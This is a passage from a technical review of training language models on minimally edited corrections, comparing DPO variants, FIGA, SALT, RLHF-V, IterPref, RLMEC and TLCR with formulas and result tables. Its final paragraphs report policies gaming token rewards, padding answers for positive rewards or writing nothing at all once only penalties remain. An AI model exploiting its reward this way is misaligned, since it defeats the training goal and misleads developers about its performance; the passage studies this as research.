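This is negative whenever the correction is longer. The correction about the Earth's crust grew from 49 to 58 words. Because the editor's additions to the last sentence made it longer, length normalisation would lower the probability of each of the nine correct opening words, from "The" to the "and" before "iron", about 16 per cent as strongly as that of a removed word, if each word counts as one token.

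With token weights, shared tokens still cancel if both copies of a token have the same weight and nothing else differs. Yu and colleagues give changed tokens more weight in their variant of DPO, but they also divide by each response's total weight, so the shared opening cancels only if the editor removed and inserted the same number of tokens.

Other methods deliberately treat the two sides differently. Dutulescu and colleagues leave the chosen response unweighted and multiply each rejected token's term by a weight. The weight depends on the dot product of the gradient that would make the rejected token more likely and the gradient for the chosen response. A large product means that penalising the token would interfere with learning the chosen response, so the token gets a small weight. The dot product measures in a real model the carry-over that ρ represents in the toy model, and the weighting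 should reduce the penalty on a shared ending.

The method makes the tokens in a shared opening more likely. Its formula gives each token in the rejected copy a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, while the chosen copy keeps a weight of 1, so a token in the opening keeps between 0.27 and 0.73 of the normal upward push. On a minimally edited pair, the method partly becomes supervised fine-tuning on text the editor left alone. That protects good text, but it would also make "38" more likely in the pencil problem. Dutulescu and colleagues tested the method on a general preference dataset, where shared openings are presumably short, and gained an average of 0.97 points over DPO across 11 benchmarks.

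Fodeh and colleagues add a supervised loss for any token of the preferred output whose probability is below a threshold. The loss deliberately includes the opening, where DPO supplies no signal. This is fairly safe with their data because they create rejected records by introducing errors into correct ones, so they know where the errors are. With human corrections, a low-probability token in the shared text may be a rare but correct word or a mistake that the editor missed, and the extra loss would teach the model to repeat such a mistake.

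### A reward model for the changed tokens

Xu and colleagues apply the comparison to a separate reward model that gives each token a score $r_t$. The reward of a response is the average of its token scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the averages of the correction, $w$, and the original, $l$. Let $U_0$ be the set of unchanged positions and $U_1$ the set of changed ones. Their loss is

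$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{T_w}-\tfrac{1}{T_l}\big)\sum_{t\in U_0}r_t+\tfrac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in U_1}r_t^{w}-\tfrac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in U_1}r_t^{l}\Big)$$

They then assume that the two responses are equally long and that an unchanged token has the same reward in both. The first sum disappears, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}\approx-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in U_1}r_t^{w}-\tfrac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in U_1}r_t^{l}\Big)$$

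Training on this loss raises the scores of inserted tokens and lowers those of removed ones.

Both assumptions can easily fail. The crust correction is nine words longer than its original, so the first sum would remain, and training would lower the scores of unchanged tokens as well. If editors usually lengthen what they correct, training would be consistently biased against ordinary text. The reward model's score for a token also depends on everything before it, so a word after a change can have different scores in the two versions, as "shows" should after "results" and "result". In practice, $U_0$ also needs an alignment between the two texts, because its definition compares them position by position and a single inserted word shifts everything after it.

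Xu and colleagues write that they "struggle to provide rigorous mathematical proof" that this allocation of reward is effective. The simplified loss has the same derivative with respect to the score of each removed token, so training on one pair penalizes "iron" and "magnetic field" equally. Any distinction has to come from other examples. If editors remove "magnetic field" in one answer and keep it in a hundred others, the reward model can learn that the phrase is harmless. This averaging reduces the effect of accidental changes, but not of a preference that the editor applies every time.

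A reward on the wrong token is sometimes harmless. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use an older theorem, by Ng and colleagues (1999), which says that two reward functions have the same best policy if they differ only by

$$\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

for some function Φ of the text so far. These differences add up to the value of Φ at the end minus its value at the start. If Φ is zero for finished texts, every answer to a prompt gains or loses the same total. A penalty of 1 on "results" does no lasting damage if the model gets the 1 back on writing "show". Without that refund, the penalty also applies to "The results of the study show", and the model learns to avoid plural subjects. For the final policy, the total reward of each text matters more than its exact placement, though good placement can make learning faster.

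The total reward is also a weak point in this design. The reward model is trained on average token rewards, but PPO sums them, so a long answer full of slightly positive tokens can receive more reward than a short one with a higher average.

### Does correcting segments remove bias and variance?

The derivation for DPO also supports Yu and colleagues' claim that correcting only the false segments excludes shallow bias and linguistic variance (their $Y_s$ and $Y_n$). The support is complete for text before the first change, where the terms cancel, and approximate for unchanged text after it, where the words are the same and only their contexts differ.

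Inside a changed segment, however, the annotator still has to choose words. Suppose an image shows four people and the model describes five. One annotator corrects this to "four people" and another to "several people". Both corrections are true, but if many annotators choose "several", vague quantities become more common in the preferred texts and the model may learn to be vague. That is a shallow bias by Yu and colleagues' definition, even though no annotator made an unnecessary edit. About 16.5 per cent of their corrections concerned numbers and 41.2 per cent objects. Annotators often have to delete a non-existent object, which could also make the preferred descriptions consistently shorter.

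Linguistic variance also remains at the changed tokens, since one annotator may write "sitting on" where another writes "seated on". There should be much less of it than between two independently written answers, which is an advantage of the method. Yu and colleagues reached a similar rate of false descriptions with 200 corrections as with about ten times as many ranked pairs, but the two datasets came from different projects and differed in more than the form of feedback.

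Comparing corrections from several editors would reveal some of the changes that come from variance or personal taste. A change that only one editor makes is more likely to be of this kind, although it could also fix an error the others missed. A change that all of them make could still reflect a taste they share.

### Token rewards that need no diff

Perhaps DPO can find the faulty words without being told where the edits are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, for the best policy $\pi^*$ under a reward $r$ and the usual drift penalty,

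$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

$V^*$ is the value of a state under that policy, including the penalty. The right-hand side is an advantage and has the form of the harmless reward changes described above. A model trained with DPO thus has an *implicit reward* for every token, computable from two probabilities. *2D-DPO* (2024) uses the same derivation.

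To test whether these implicit rewards could be used to find errors, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The rewards changed mostly at the altered facts, and the second alteration stood out even though it came after the first.

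The result is encouraging because the model had seen only whole-answer preferences. But it rests on a few selected examples, with no count of how often the rewards miss an error or mark a correct word as wrong, and its authors call for a larger study. The theorem doesn't replace such a study, because it guarantees only that the implicit rewards are advantages for some reward function. How close that function is to what people want depends on the training data.

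Other work gives reasons for caution. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that a DPO model differs from its reference model mostly in the early tokens of a response. Independently written answers usually diverge near the start, so these early differences may reflect how the pairs were written more than where the errors are. If two responses differed only in a late edit, their shared opening would provide no direct signal. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* argues that using the same probabilities to generate language and to measure reward creates a conflict that can misplace credit, and it trains a separate model to score tokens. In *TGDPO*, a separate token-level reward guides the DPO loss. A developer could use an edit-derived reward for this, but TGDPO's derivation would not correct mistakes in that reward.

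*TokenRatio* proposes a preference model that compares two candidates for the next token after the same prefix. A correction provides such a comparison at its first change. At later changes the prefixes differ, so the comparison is less clean. This suggests truncating both versions after the first changed span, which would also remove the shared ending and its interference.

According to the equation for implicit rewards, their sum over a span equals the reward within the span plus the value of the position where it ends, minus the value of the position where it starts. The starting value is the same for both spans, so training on a shortened pair assumes that the preferred span leaves the model in a better position to continue. The editor, however, judged two finished texts. Correcting "results" to "result" clearly improves the finished text, but the model can continue almost equally well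 from either noun, and training on the nouns alone would teach it to prefer the singular.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, avoid this mismatch by changing the editor's task. Their editor looks for the first point at which a response breaks an instruction and replaces as little as possible there. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. If $s_k$ is the text before a violation and $y_k^\star$ is its replacement, the training loss is

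$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_k^\star\mid s_k)\big]$$

On average, a replacement is shorter than two tokens. A rule that looks for the first failure would select "shows" after the plural noun, because nothing has gone wrong before the verb, and it would select "38" in the pencil problem. The loss contains no rejected text, so it also avoids the downward push that makes DPO risky on similar pairs. (They formulate a DPO version as well but leave its comparison to later work.)

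In the main experiment, training only on the replacements produced 87 per cent compliance with the instructions, compared with 40 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on the same texts, including the parts the model had written itself. The edit-trained model also had a penalty for drifting from its starting point, but it remained ahead without that penalty. The instructions included writing only in capital letters and using no commas, so a program could locate some violations. The method still depends on the editor finding the true first failure, which is much harder when the fault is a false claim or a bad inference.

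## Training experiments with weighted losses

Training only on the replacements is the extreme form of a weighted loss, with a weight of 1 on inserted tokens and 0 on all others. Other methods use milder weights, and several also penalise the words the editor removed. Their results are hard to interpret because researchers usually introduce a new loss together with a new set of corrections, and either could explain a better score. Edited pairs can help even with an unweighted loss, since the two texts differ in little besides the edit. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers need to train a model on the same pairs with and without them.

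*Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earlier methods, which used the diff without weighting the loss. Liu, Jia and colleagues took pairs of texts, the first in conflict with human values and the second not, and fine-tuned a language model to write out the chain of edits that turns one into the other. They then refined the model with reinforcement learning. They report better results than previous methods on three benchmarks. Because the model learns the diff as additional text, the experiment does not show whether removed words should be penalized.

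### FIGA's rewards and penalties

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, cite that work as their reason for using Levenshtein distance, but their method, FIGA, turns the diff into token weights. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chat model that is weak by present standards. To find prompts it answered badly, they kept those where a reward model scored Alpaca's answer below 1 and an existing answer above 3, with a gap of more than 3.5. ChatGPT then revised Alpaca's answer, using the existing answer as a guide and changing as little as possible. This produced 17,333 pairs.

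Write $\hat y$ for the original and $\tilde y$ for the correction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \tilde r_t\log\pi(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+\sum_t \hat r_t\log\pi(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

In the first sum, the weight $\tilde r_t$ is 1 for tokens that ChatGPT inserted or substituted and 0 for tokens it kept. In the second sum, $\hat r_t$ is 0.5 for tokens that ChatGPT deleted or replaced, unless the model gave the token a probability below about 55 per cent (a negative log-probability of 0.6 or more), in which case the penalty is zero. In the first sentence about the Earth's crust, "aluminum" would have a weight of 1, and "iron" would be penalised only if the model had given it a probability above about 55 per cent.

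The exception may look like a detail, but the method fails without it:

| Training variant | Average score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| Full method | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| No penalty on removed tokens | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Penalty on every removed token | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| Penalty only on removed tokens the model found unlikely | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Weight of 0.3 on unchanged tokens | 33.0 | 32.2 |
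| Existing answers in place of ChatGPT's revisions | 31.1 | 26.7 |

A model trained with a penalty on every removed token ended up worse than Alpaca had been at the start. This loss could do damage even if every removed token were an error, so the result does not establish that most of them were harmless. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss keeps improving as a removed token becomes less likely. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. For a removed token with probability $p$, the downward push on its score is $0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.05 for a token at 90 per cent and almost 0.5 for a token at 1 per cent. The push is therefore strongest on tokens the model would hardly ever write, where there is little to gain and the parameters can still drift.

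Guo and colleagues give a different reason for the threshold, which is to penalise poor tokens that the model is confident about. This seems sensible for single words, but it may misplace the penalty within longer spans. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that improves the rejected response of a pair, using the preferred response as a guide, then compares the improved version with the rejected one by Levenshtein distance and emphasises the differing tokens in DPO. It also reports that the first token of an incorrect span typically has a low probability and the tokens after it have much higher ones. If an answer credits Marie Curie with a discovery made by Rosalind Franklin, FIGA's threshold could exempt "Marie", where the mistake began, and penalise "Curie", which correctly follows "Marie".

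The benefit of the penalty is also narrower than it looks from the averages. Guo and colleagues average seven scores, including a reward-model score multiplied by ten and two ratings of open-ended answers that stay near 8. With the penalty, the average rises from 34.2 to 34.9. All of that rise comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the changes in the other six scores nearly cancel out. Better truthfulness would be valuable, but one test on one model is weak evidence that the penalty improves it.

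### Choosing which words to encourage

Guo and colleagues also compared the diff with other ways of selecting the tokens to encourage. These variants all omit the penalty on removed words, so the fair baseline is the diff's score without it, 34.2.

The first alternative, "bag of words", encourages a word in the correction only if it appears nowhere in the original, and it averaged 32.7. Because it ignores word order, it encourages nothing when an editor changes "dogs chase cats" to "cats chase dogs". In the other methods, ChatGPT identifies which tokens affect the quality of the text. These averaged 31.4 with graded weights and 31.6 with yes-or-no judgments. The graded version gives a weight of 0.3 to every word ChatGPT doesn't mention, which could lower its score by itself, but the yes-or-no version has no such weight and does little better.

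Selecting words with the diff thus worked better than having ChatGPT judge which words matter, by at least 2.6 points. Roughly three-quarters of each gap again comes from TruthfulQA. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the diff finds errors, because it concerns the words the edits added, not the ones they removed. Perhaps the diff does well because it covers whole replacement phrases, including small words that a judge would consider unimportant but that the model still has to write.

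ChatGPT's revisions seem to have mattered more than the penalty. When Guo and colleagues kept the loss but replaced the revisions with the existing answers, the average fell by 3.8 points, even though the reward model gave the existing answers an average of 3.94 and the revisions only 1.78. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the revisions staying closer to what Alpaca would write. Another possible reason is that the existing answers differ from the originals by nearly twice as many edits, so the diff marks more words that only rephrase the original. The experiment applies the diff-based loss to both kinds of text, so it can't show whether minimal edits are better training data in general or only give cleaner labels.

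Comparing FIGA with ordinary fine-tuning on the same revisions would isolate the effect of the weights. The paper reports a score of 31.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but that baseline may have trained on the existing answers, because the paper elsewhere describes ordinary fine-tuning as the special case of FIGA "without revision". If so, its gap to FIGA combines the effects of the weights and the revisions. The variant that gives unchanged tokens a weight of 0.3 is a cleaner test because it changes nothing else. It scored 1.9 points below the full method, which is some evidence that ignoring unchanged tokens helped.

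### Corrections by clinicians

ChatGPT wrote FIGA's corrections for training, whereas *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used corrections that people had made during their work. Abridge AI's app records consultations and drafts clinical notes, which doctors and scribes then edit. The researchers gave them no instructions. The training set contained 1,279 short summaries from the notes of seven physicians, and only 6.17 per cent of the tokens in the edited summaries differed from the drafts.

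Their loss, SALT, has three parts. It raises the probability of the words in the edited summary, does the same for the words in the draft that the clinician kept, and lowers the probability of the words the clinician removed:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{edited}}\log p_t-\sum_{\text{kept in draft}}\log p_t-\sum_{\text{removed}}\log(1-p_t)$$

The last term is called *unlikelihood* loss. Its downward push on a token's raw score equals $p$, so it is 0.9 for a token at 90 per cent and 0.01 for a token at 1 per cent. This is the reverse of FIGA's penalty. It fades as a word becomes unlikely, and so does gradually what FIGA's threshold does abruptly. (The paper's notation is inconsistent. One printed formula applies the penalty to inserted words as well, and the appendix gives removed words a weight of −1, which would turn the penalty into a reward. The version above follows the paper's description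 in words.)

Yao and colleagues trained T5-small, a small summarisation model, in several ways and compared its summaries with the clinicians' edited versions. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. They also counted how often the new summaries contained words that a clinician had removed from the draft or added to it, leaving out common function words. The table gives these counts relative to plain fine-tuning on the edited summaries:

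| Training | ROUGE-1 | Removed words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.77 | 1 | 1 |
| More weight on changed words | 57.84 | 0.992 | 1.043 |
| Less weight on changed words | 57.70 | 0.982 | 0.889 |
| Draft only, with its kept and removed words marked | 57.57 | 0.833 | 0.824 |
| Full SALT | 58.39 | 0.946 | 0.926 |

Reweighting the changed words made almost no difference to ROUGE-1, but the test was weak. The appendix mentions weights of 1.2 and 0.5. If the weight of 1.2 applied to the inserted words, it raised their share of the loss only from about 6 to about 7 per cent. Yakovleva and colleagues raised the share of the replacements to 100 per cent and saw a very large effect.

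Full SALT gained 0.62 points over plain fine-tuning. The 95 per cent intervals, from five random samples of the training data, are ±0.57 and ±0.28, so they overlap slightly. The word counts make it harder to attribute the gain to the penalty alone. SALT reduced the use of removed words by about 5 per cent, as intended, but also reduced the use of added words by about 7 per cent. It increased the use of words the clinicians had kept by about 3 per cent. SALT trains on those words twice, once in the draft and once in the edited summary, so part of its advantage could come from the repetition. The counts of medical concepts are more favourable. The use of added concepts rose by about 7 per cent, although the use of removed ones fell by only 1 per cent.

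On T5-large, full SALT scored 63.47 on ROUGE-1 and plain fine-tuning scored 64.28, so the earlier gain became a loss. However, the clinicians had edited drafts from T5-small, so a penalty based on the words they removed may miss the mistakes T5-large makes.

### Does the second text have to be a correction?

Another experiment by Yao and colleagues helps separate the effect of the edited pairs from that of the penalty. They took reference summaries that people had written independently and treated them as edits of the model's output, calling them *imitation edits*. Far more tokens differed than in real edits, 45.59 per cent on average, so they cleaned up the labels. They penalised only runs of at least two removed tokens, because a single one is often a punctuation mark or a plural ending, and they discarded pairs in which too much had changed. This lowered the share to 19.07 per cent and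 removed about a fifth of the data.

With independently written summaries as references, SALT improved ROUGE-1 over plain fine-tuning on the same references by 0.48 points on clinical conversations and by 0.62 and 0.47 on two sets of news summaries. With real corrections, the gain was 0.62. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different test sets, but the penalty apparently didn't need a minimally edited text to be useful. This weakens the idea that the penalty works because an editor has pointed out the faulty words, since no editor did so in the independently written summaries. A simpler explanation is that SALT teaches the model to avoid its habitual wording whenever it differs from the reference, whether or not that wording is wrong.

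Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, on the clinicians' corrections with both SALT and ordinary DPO. Both methods used the same pairs, so the difference in scores comes from the losses. SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.394, against 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings and 0.381 for plain fine-tuning. On METEOR, another measure of overlap, the scores were 0.320, 0.301 and 0.292 respectively. They suspect that DPO does worse because it penalises the whole draft, although most of the draft's words remain in the edited version. They suggest penalising only the removed tokens, which researchers working on code later did.

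All these measures reward a summary for matching the clinicians' wording, in style as well as substance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell preferential edits from repairs and argue that future work should distinguish the two.

### Weighted DPO for image descriptions

The corrections that Yu and colleagues collected for RLHF-V leave less room for taste, because annotators changed only the parts of a response that misdescribed an image. They corrected about 1,400 responses by Muffin, a model that combines an image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Yu and colleagues then trained Muffin with *dense direct preference optimisation*, or DDPO. It replaces the log-probability of a response in the DPO loss with a weighted average. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $C$ the set of changed ones,

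$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log p_t\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

They set γ, the weight on changed tokens, to 5. In a response with 60 unchanged and 4 changed tokens, equal weights would give the changed tokens 4/64 of the score, or about 6 per cent. With a weight of 5, they count as 20 tokens, so $N$ is 80 and their share is 25 per cent.

Yu and colleagues measured the result on 146 prompts, for which human annotators marked every false statement. They call a false statement about an image a *hallucination*. The share of responses with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7 per cent for the original Muffin to 55.5 per cent. The ablations allow a rough division of this improvement, which is easier to follow in numbers of responses:

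| Training | Responses with a hallucination, out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 109 |
| Fine-tuning on short questions about images, no corrections | 95 |
| The same, then corrections with plain DPO | 84 |
| The same, then corrections with DDPO | 81 |

Fine-tuning on an existing question-answering dataset accounts for 14 of the 28 responses, training on the corrections with ordinary DPO for 11, and the weighting for 3. Yu and colleagues cite this last step as the advantage of DDPO. But a difference of three responses in 146 could easily be chance, and it isn't consistent across types of error. DDPO made position errors in 11 responses and ordinary DPO in 17, but DDPO made number errors in 21 and ordinary DPO in 17. They tied on objects, the most common type. On a second benchmark, DDPO is ahead by two responses in 96, but those 96 questions are also part of the 146, so this is hardly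 independent confirmation.

Besides the weights, the comparison changes how the tokens' log-probabilities are combined. Ordinary DPO adds them up, whereas DDPO averages them. In the example, each changed token has a sixteenth (5 divided by 80) of the influence on the score it has in ordinary DPO, and each unchanged token has an eightieth. Averaging shrinks the whole margin between the two responses, much as a smaller β would. A fairer test would average in both cases and set γ to 1 in one of them.

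The corrections themselves helped, since plain DPO removed hallucinations from 11 responses that still had them after fine-tuning alone. This result doesn't prove that the edits had to be minimal, because the experiment compares training on corrections with no preference training.

Some later variants of DPO weight tokens without using a diff. Dutulescu and colleagues use gradients, *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses token frequencies, and *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) compares pairs of chosen and rejected tokens. Diffs have remained attractive for code, where running the program shows whether a correction worked.

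### Programs that have to pass tests

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write programming tasks, each with a program and tests. At the first attempt, 36.7 per cent of the programs passed. The others went through up to five rounds of revision guided by the error messages, which raised the pass rate to 67.5 per cent. Each preference pair combines the final program with a randomly chosen earlier version that had failed. Unlike in FIGA and RLHF-V, the "original" is therefore not an output of the model being trained.

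The diff works on whole lines. A program finds the longest sequence of lines that both versions share, and every other line counts as changed. Wu and colleagues then modify DPO on one side only. In the notation used for DPO above, with $\delta_t$ for a token's gain in log-probability over the reference model and $D$ for the tokens in the changed lines of the failing program, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\Delta(y_w)-\sum_{t\in D}\delta_t\Big]\Big)$$

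The loss counts all tokens of the correct program but only the changed lines of the failing one. One of their examples shows why using whole lines can be useful. A function meant to compute a sample variance divides by the number of values instead of that number minus one. The repair adds a pair of brackets and "− 1". A diff over individual symbols would find only insertions, leaving nothing in the faulty program to penalise. A line diff marks the whole faulty line, including its correct symbols.

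Unlike the clinicians' corrections, these pairs went through a filter against changes of taste. Wu and colleagues discarded pairs if the changed lines of the failing program were only comments, and pairs whose two programs had the same syntactic structure. GPT-4o then judged whether the rest differed in their logic, and pairs that differed only in formatting, comments or variable names had to go. This last step reduced about 84,000 pairs to 59,302. Even when the purpose of an edit was to make a program pass its tests, nearly a third of the remaining pairs did not survive this check. (The judge may have been too strict. Renaming a function can make a test pass if the test calls it by the new name.)

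The models' average scores on five coding benchmarks, some with more than one version, were:

| Model | Before training | DPO | RPO | Masked DPO | Masked RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | – | 42.7 | – | 56.3 |
| StarCoder2-15B | – | – | 30.9 | – | 43.7 |

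RPO is DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred program, and "masked" refers to the version that ignores unchanged lines in the failing program. If the baselines trained on the same pairs, the whole improvement comes from the mask, since neither unmasked method raised any model's average. In RLHF-V, by contrast, plain DPO achieved most of the improvement available from the corrections. A difference in the texts may explain this. A repaired program often repeats long stretches of the failing one after the first change, and DPO's upward and downward effects on the probability of that repeated text no longer cancel.

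Part of the gain could come from extra training on correct code. The mask excludes the unchanged lines from the loss only in the failing program, so training still pushes up the probability of every line in the correct one, much as supervised fine-tuning does. RPO also adds such a push, but it did worse than DPO on both models with a DPO baseline, so extra supervision on correct code is evidently not enough. It seems to matter that the penalty spares the shared lines, although masking them in both programs would test this more directly.

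Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, apply a similar loss to pairs that no editor produced. The model in training writes ten programs and a set of tests for each task. A ranking method scores the programs by the tests they pass and the tests by the programs that pass them, and the tests that the top-ranked program passes then decide which programs count as correct. Zhang and colleagues look for a correct and an incorrect program that begin and end with the same text, and they treat everything between the shared opening and the shared ending as changed. Their loss doubles the weight of this middle part and drops the ending of the incorrect program:

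$$\text{margin}=2\beta\,\delta(\text{middle}_w)-2\beta\,\delta(\text{middle}_l)+\beta\,\delta(\text{ending}_w)$$

The shared ending of the correct program remains and receives only an upward push.

This method is coarse. In the answer about the Earth's crust, it would mark 40 of 49 words, from "iron" in the first sentence through the last word, including all of the unchanged second sentence. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by preferring pairs with long shared openings and endings.

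With programs, however, the marked part is certain to contain a cause of the failure. If two programs have the same opening and ending, and one passes a test that the other fails, the difference in the middle must be responsible, provided the programs behave the same way on every run. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by having a model continue from each version of the middle part. Up to 90.02 per cent of the continuations from the correct version produced a working program, compared with 3.17 per cent from the incorrect one. This comes close to measuring the advantage directly, because it compares the expected outcomes of two alternatives after the same opening. However, it gives credit to the middle part as a whole and doesn't show which tokens deserve that credit.

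The method improved a version of Qwen2.5-Coder by a relative 42.86 per cent on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks. A rise from 7 to 10 solved problems would give the same percentage, so the gain may amount to a few additional solved problems. The loss also combines two changes, the doubled weight and the missing ending, and this figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

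## Training experiments with token rewards in reinforcement learning

Weighted losses need both an original answer and its correction, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new answers that nobody has corrected. The developer therefore trains a second model on existing corrections to predict how an editor would treat each token of a new answer.

### From corrections to a reward for each token

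*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that rewrites wrong solutions. Its method, RLMEC, starts from Llama 2 models (2023) with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on either multiple-choice questions or mathematics. These models write solutions, and Claude 2 (2023) receives the wrong ones with the question and a reference solution. Claude 2 identifies the first faulty step, then repairs the solution with as few changes as possible. A copy of the starting model learns both tasks from Claude 2's answers and becomes the reward model.

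In Chen and colleagues' example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The policy's solution correctly gives 24 clips for May, but continues with "24/2 = 12 clips in April". The rewriting model identifies this second sentence as the first error and changes it to 48 clips in April.

The reward comes from the rewriting model's probabilities. It reads the question, the reference solution and the policy's solution, then computes a probability $P_t$ for each token of the policy's solution, given the tokens before it. If the solution is wrong, the reward is

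$$r_t=\text{clip}(P_t-0.5,\;-0.1,\;0)$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A token with a probability of 0.03 gives −0.47, which becomes −0.1. A probability of 0.45 gives −0.05, which is within the limits, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.45, which becomes 0. In a correct solution, the limits are 0 and 0.5, so the same three tokens would receive 0, 0 and 0.45.

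This reward avoids some of the difficulties with diffs because it doesn't require an alignment between two texts. In "the the cat", a good rewriting model gives "cat" a high probability after the first "the", so the second "the" gets the penalty. If the model would insert "not" into "The bridge is safe", it gives "safe" a low probability, whereas a diff would label only the gap before "safe". But the rewards are less reliable after the first mistake. The rewriting model learned to write each token after corrected text, but when it scores a wrong solution, the later tokens follow text that still contains the mistake.

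RLMEC uses the diff in a separate *imitation term*. This term trains the policy to write the corrected solution from the question alone, with more weight on the tokens that the correction replaced or added. It is a weighted supervised loss, much like FIGA's.

*TLCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a classifier on the diff's labels. It uses conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. It gives both responses to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, prompting it to analyze why people preferred one and then revise the other with as few changes as possible. Removed tokens are labeled negative (0), inserted tokens positive (1), and unchanged tokens neutral (0.5). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the *discriminator*, learns to predict these values, outputting a number $D$ for each token. The reward is $2D-1$, so a token with $D=0.9$ receives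 0.8 and one with $D=0.2$ receives −0.6.

Yoon and colleagues describe these values as the discriminator's confidence, but one can be more exact. Among tokens that the discriminator cannot tell apart, let $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_0$ be the shares with positive, negative and neutral labels. The training loss is lowest when $D=p_++\tfrac12p_0$, and since the shares add up to 1,

$$2D-1=p_+-p_-$$

The reward therefore estimates how consistently GPT-4 inserts or removes a token, not how serious an error is. If GPT-4 removed a harmless stock phrase 95 per cent of the time but a false claim only 60 per cent of the time, because it sometimes missed the claim, the stock phrase would receive the larger penalty.

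In the published examples, the discriminator gives negative scores to part of a wrong year and to "Elon Musk" where the name is incorrect. It also marks "samoosa" negative and "samosa" positive. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to an apparent spelling error, but "samoosa" is a standard spelling in South Africa. The discriminator predicted test-set labels with 81.4 per cent accuracy, which they present as evidence that it aligns with human preferences. But the test labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure measures how well the discriminator predicts GPT-4's edits.

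*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on ordinary preference pairs, without an editor. The model learns to generate the preferred response when given the rejected one, and to repeat the preferred response when given that. During reinforcement learning, it generates its own version of the policy's response, and each policy token before the first difference receives a reward of 1. From that point on, the reward model predicts each next token from the policy's text so far, and the policy's token receives −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches. In the paper's example, the four words of "Making bombs is unsafe" each receive 1, and the next three tokens receive −1, 0 and −1.

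The two responses in a preference pair can differ in almost every word, so the preferred response is not a minimal correction of the other. This method deducts 1 point from a token if any other token is more likely, so a synonym can lose a full point. RLMEC, by contrast, gives a token with a probability of 0.45 a penalty of only 0.05. Under this method, a mistake near the start can even earn a reward if the reward model repeats it.

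Xu and colleagues' token reward model, by contrast, learns its scores only from comparisons between whole answers.

### What happens when training uses only penalties

Once each token has a reward, the training algorithm decides how far its effect extends. RLMEC applies each reward only to the token that received it. In the notation used earlier, the main part of its update is

$$\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\,r_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

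with a limit on the ratio. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the parameters must move to make the token more likely. There is no value function, and later rewards don't affect earlier tokens. In the pencil problem, a penalty on the final "30" would leave the faulty product "38" untouched, so the method depends on the rewriting model finding the first error. RLMEC also takes its solutions from the starting model, not from the policy as it changes, so it is closer to a weighted loss on fixed texts than its name suggests.

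Xu et al. and Yoon et al. use PPO, which makes token rewards less local than they seem because a token's advantage also depends on the rewards that follow it. Once the value function has learned that "38" usually leads to a penalty, "38" receives a negative advantage even if the reward model penalises only "30".

PPO also adds up the token rewards, so the length of a response affects its total reward. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive ones. When they removed the positive rewards, the responses became shorter. In both cases, the policy drifted far from its starting point. The shortening was more extreme when Zhou and colleagues used only negative scores. Gemma-2B wrote nothing in 68.5 per cent of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote nothing in 86 per cent, because an empty answer scores 0 and no answer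 can score higher.

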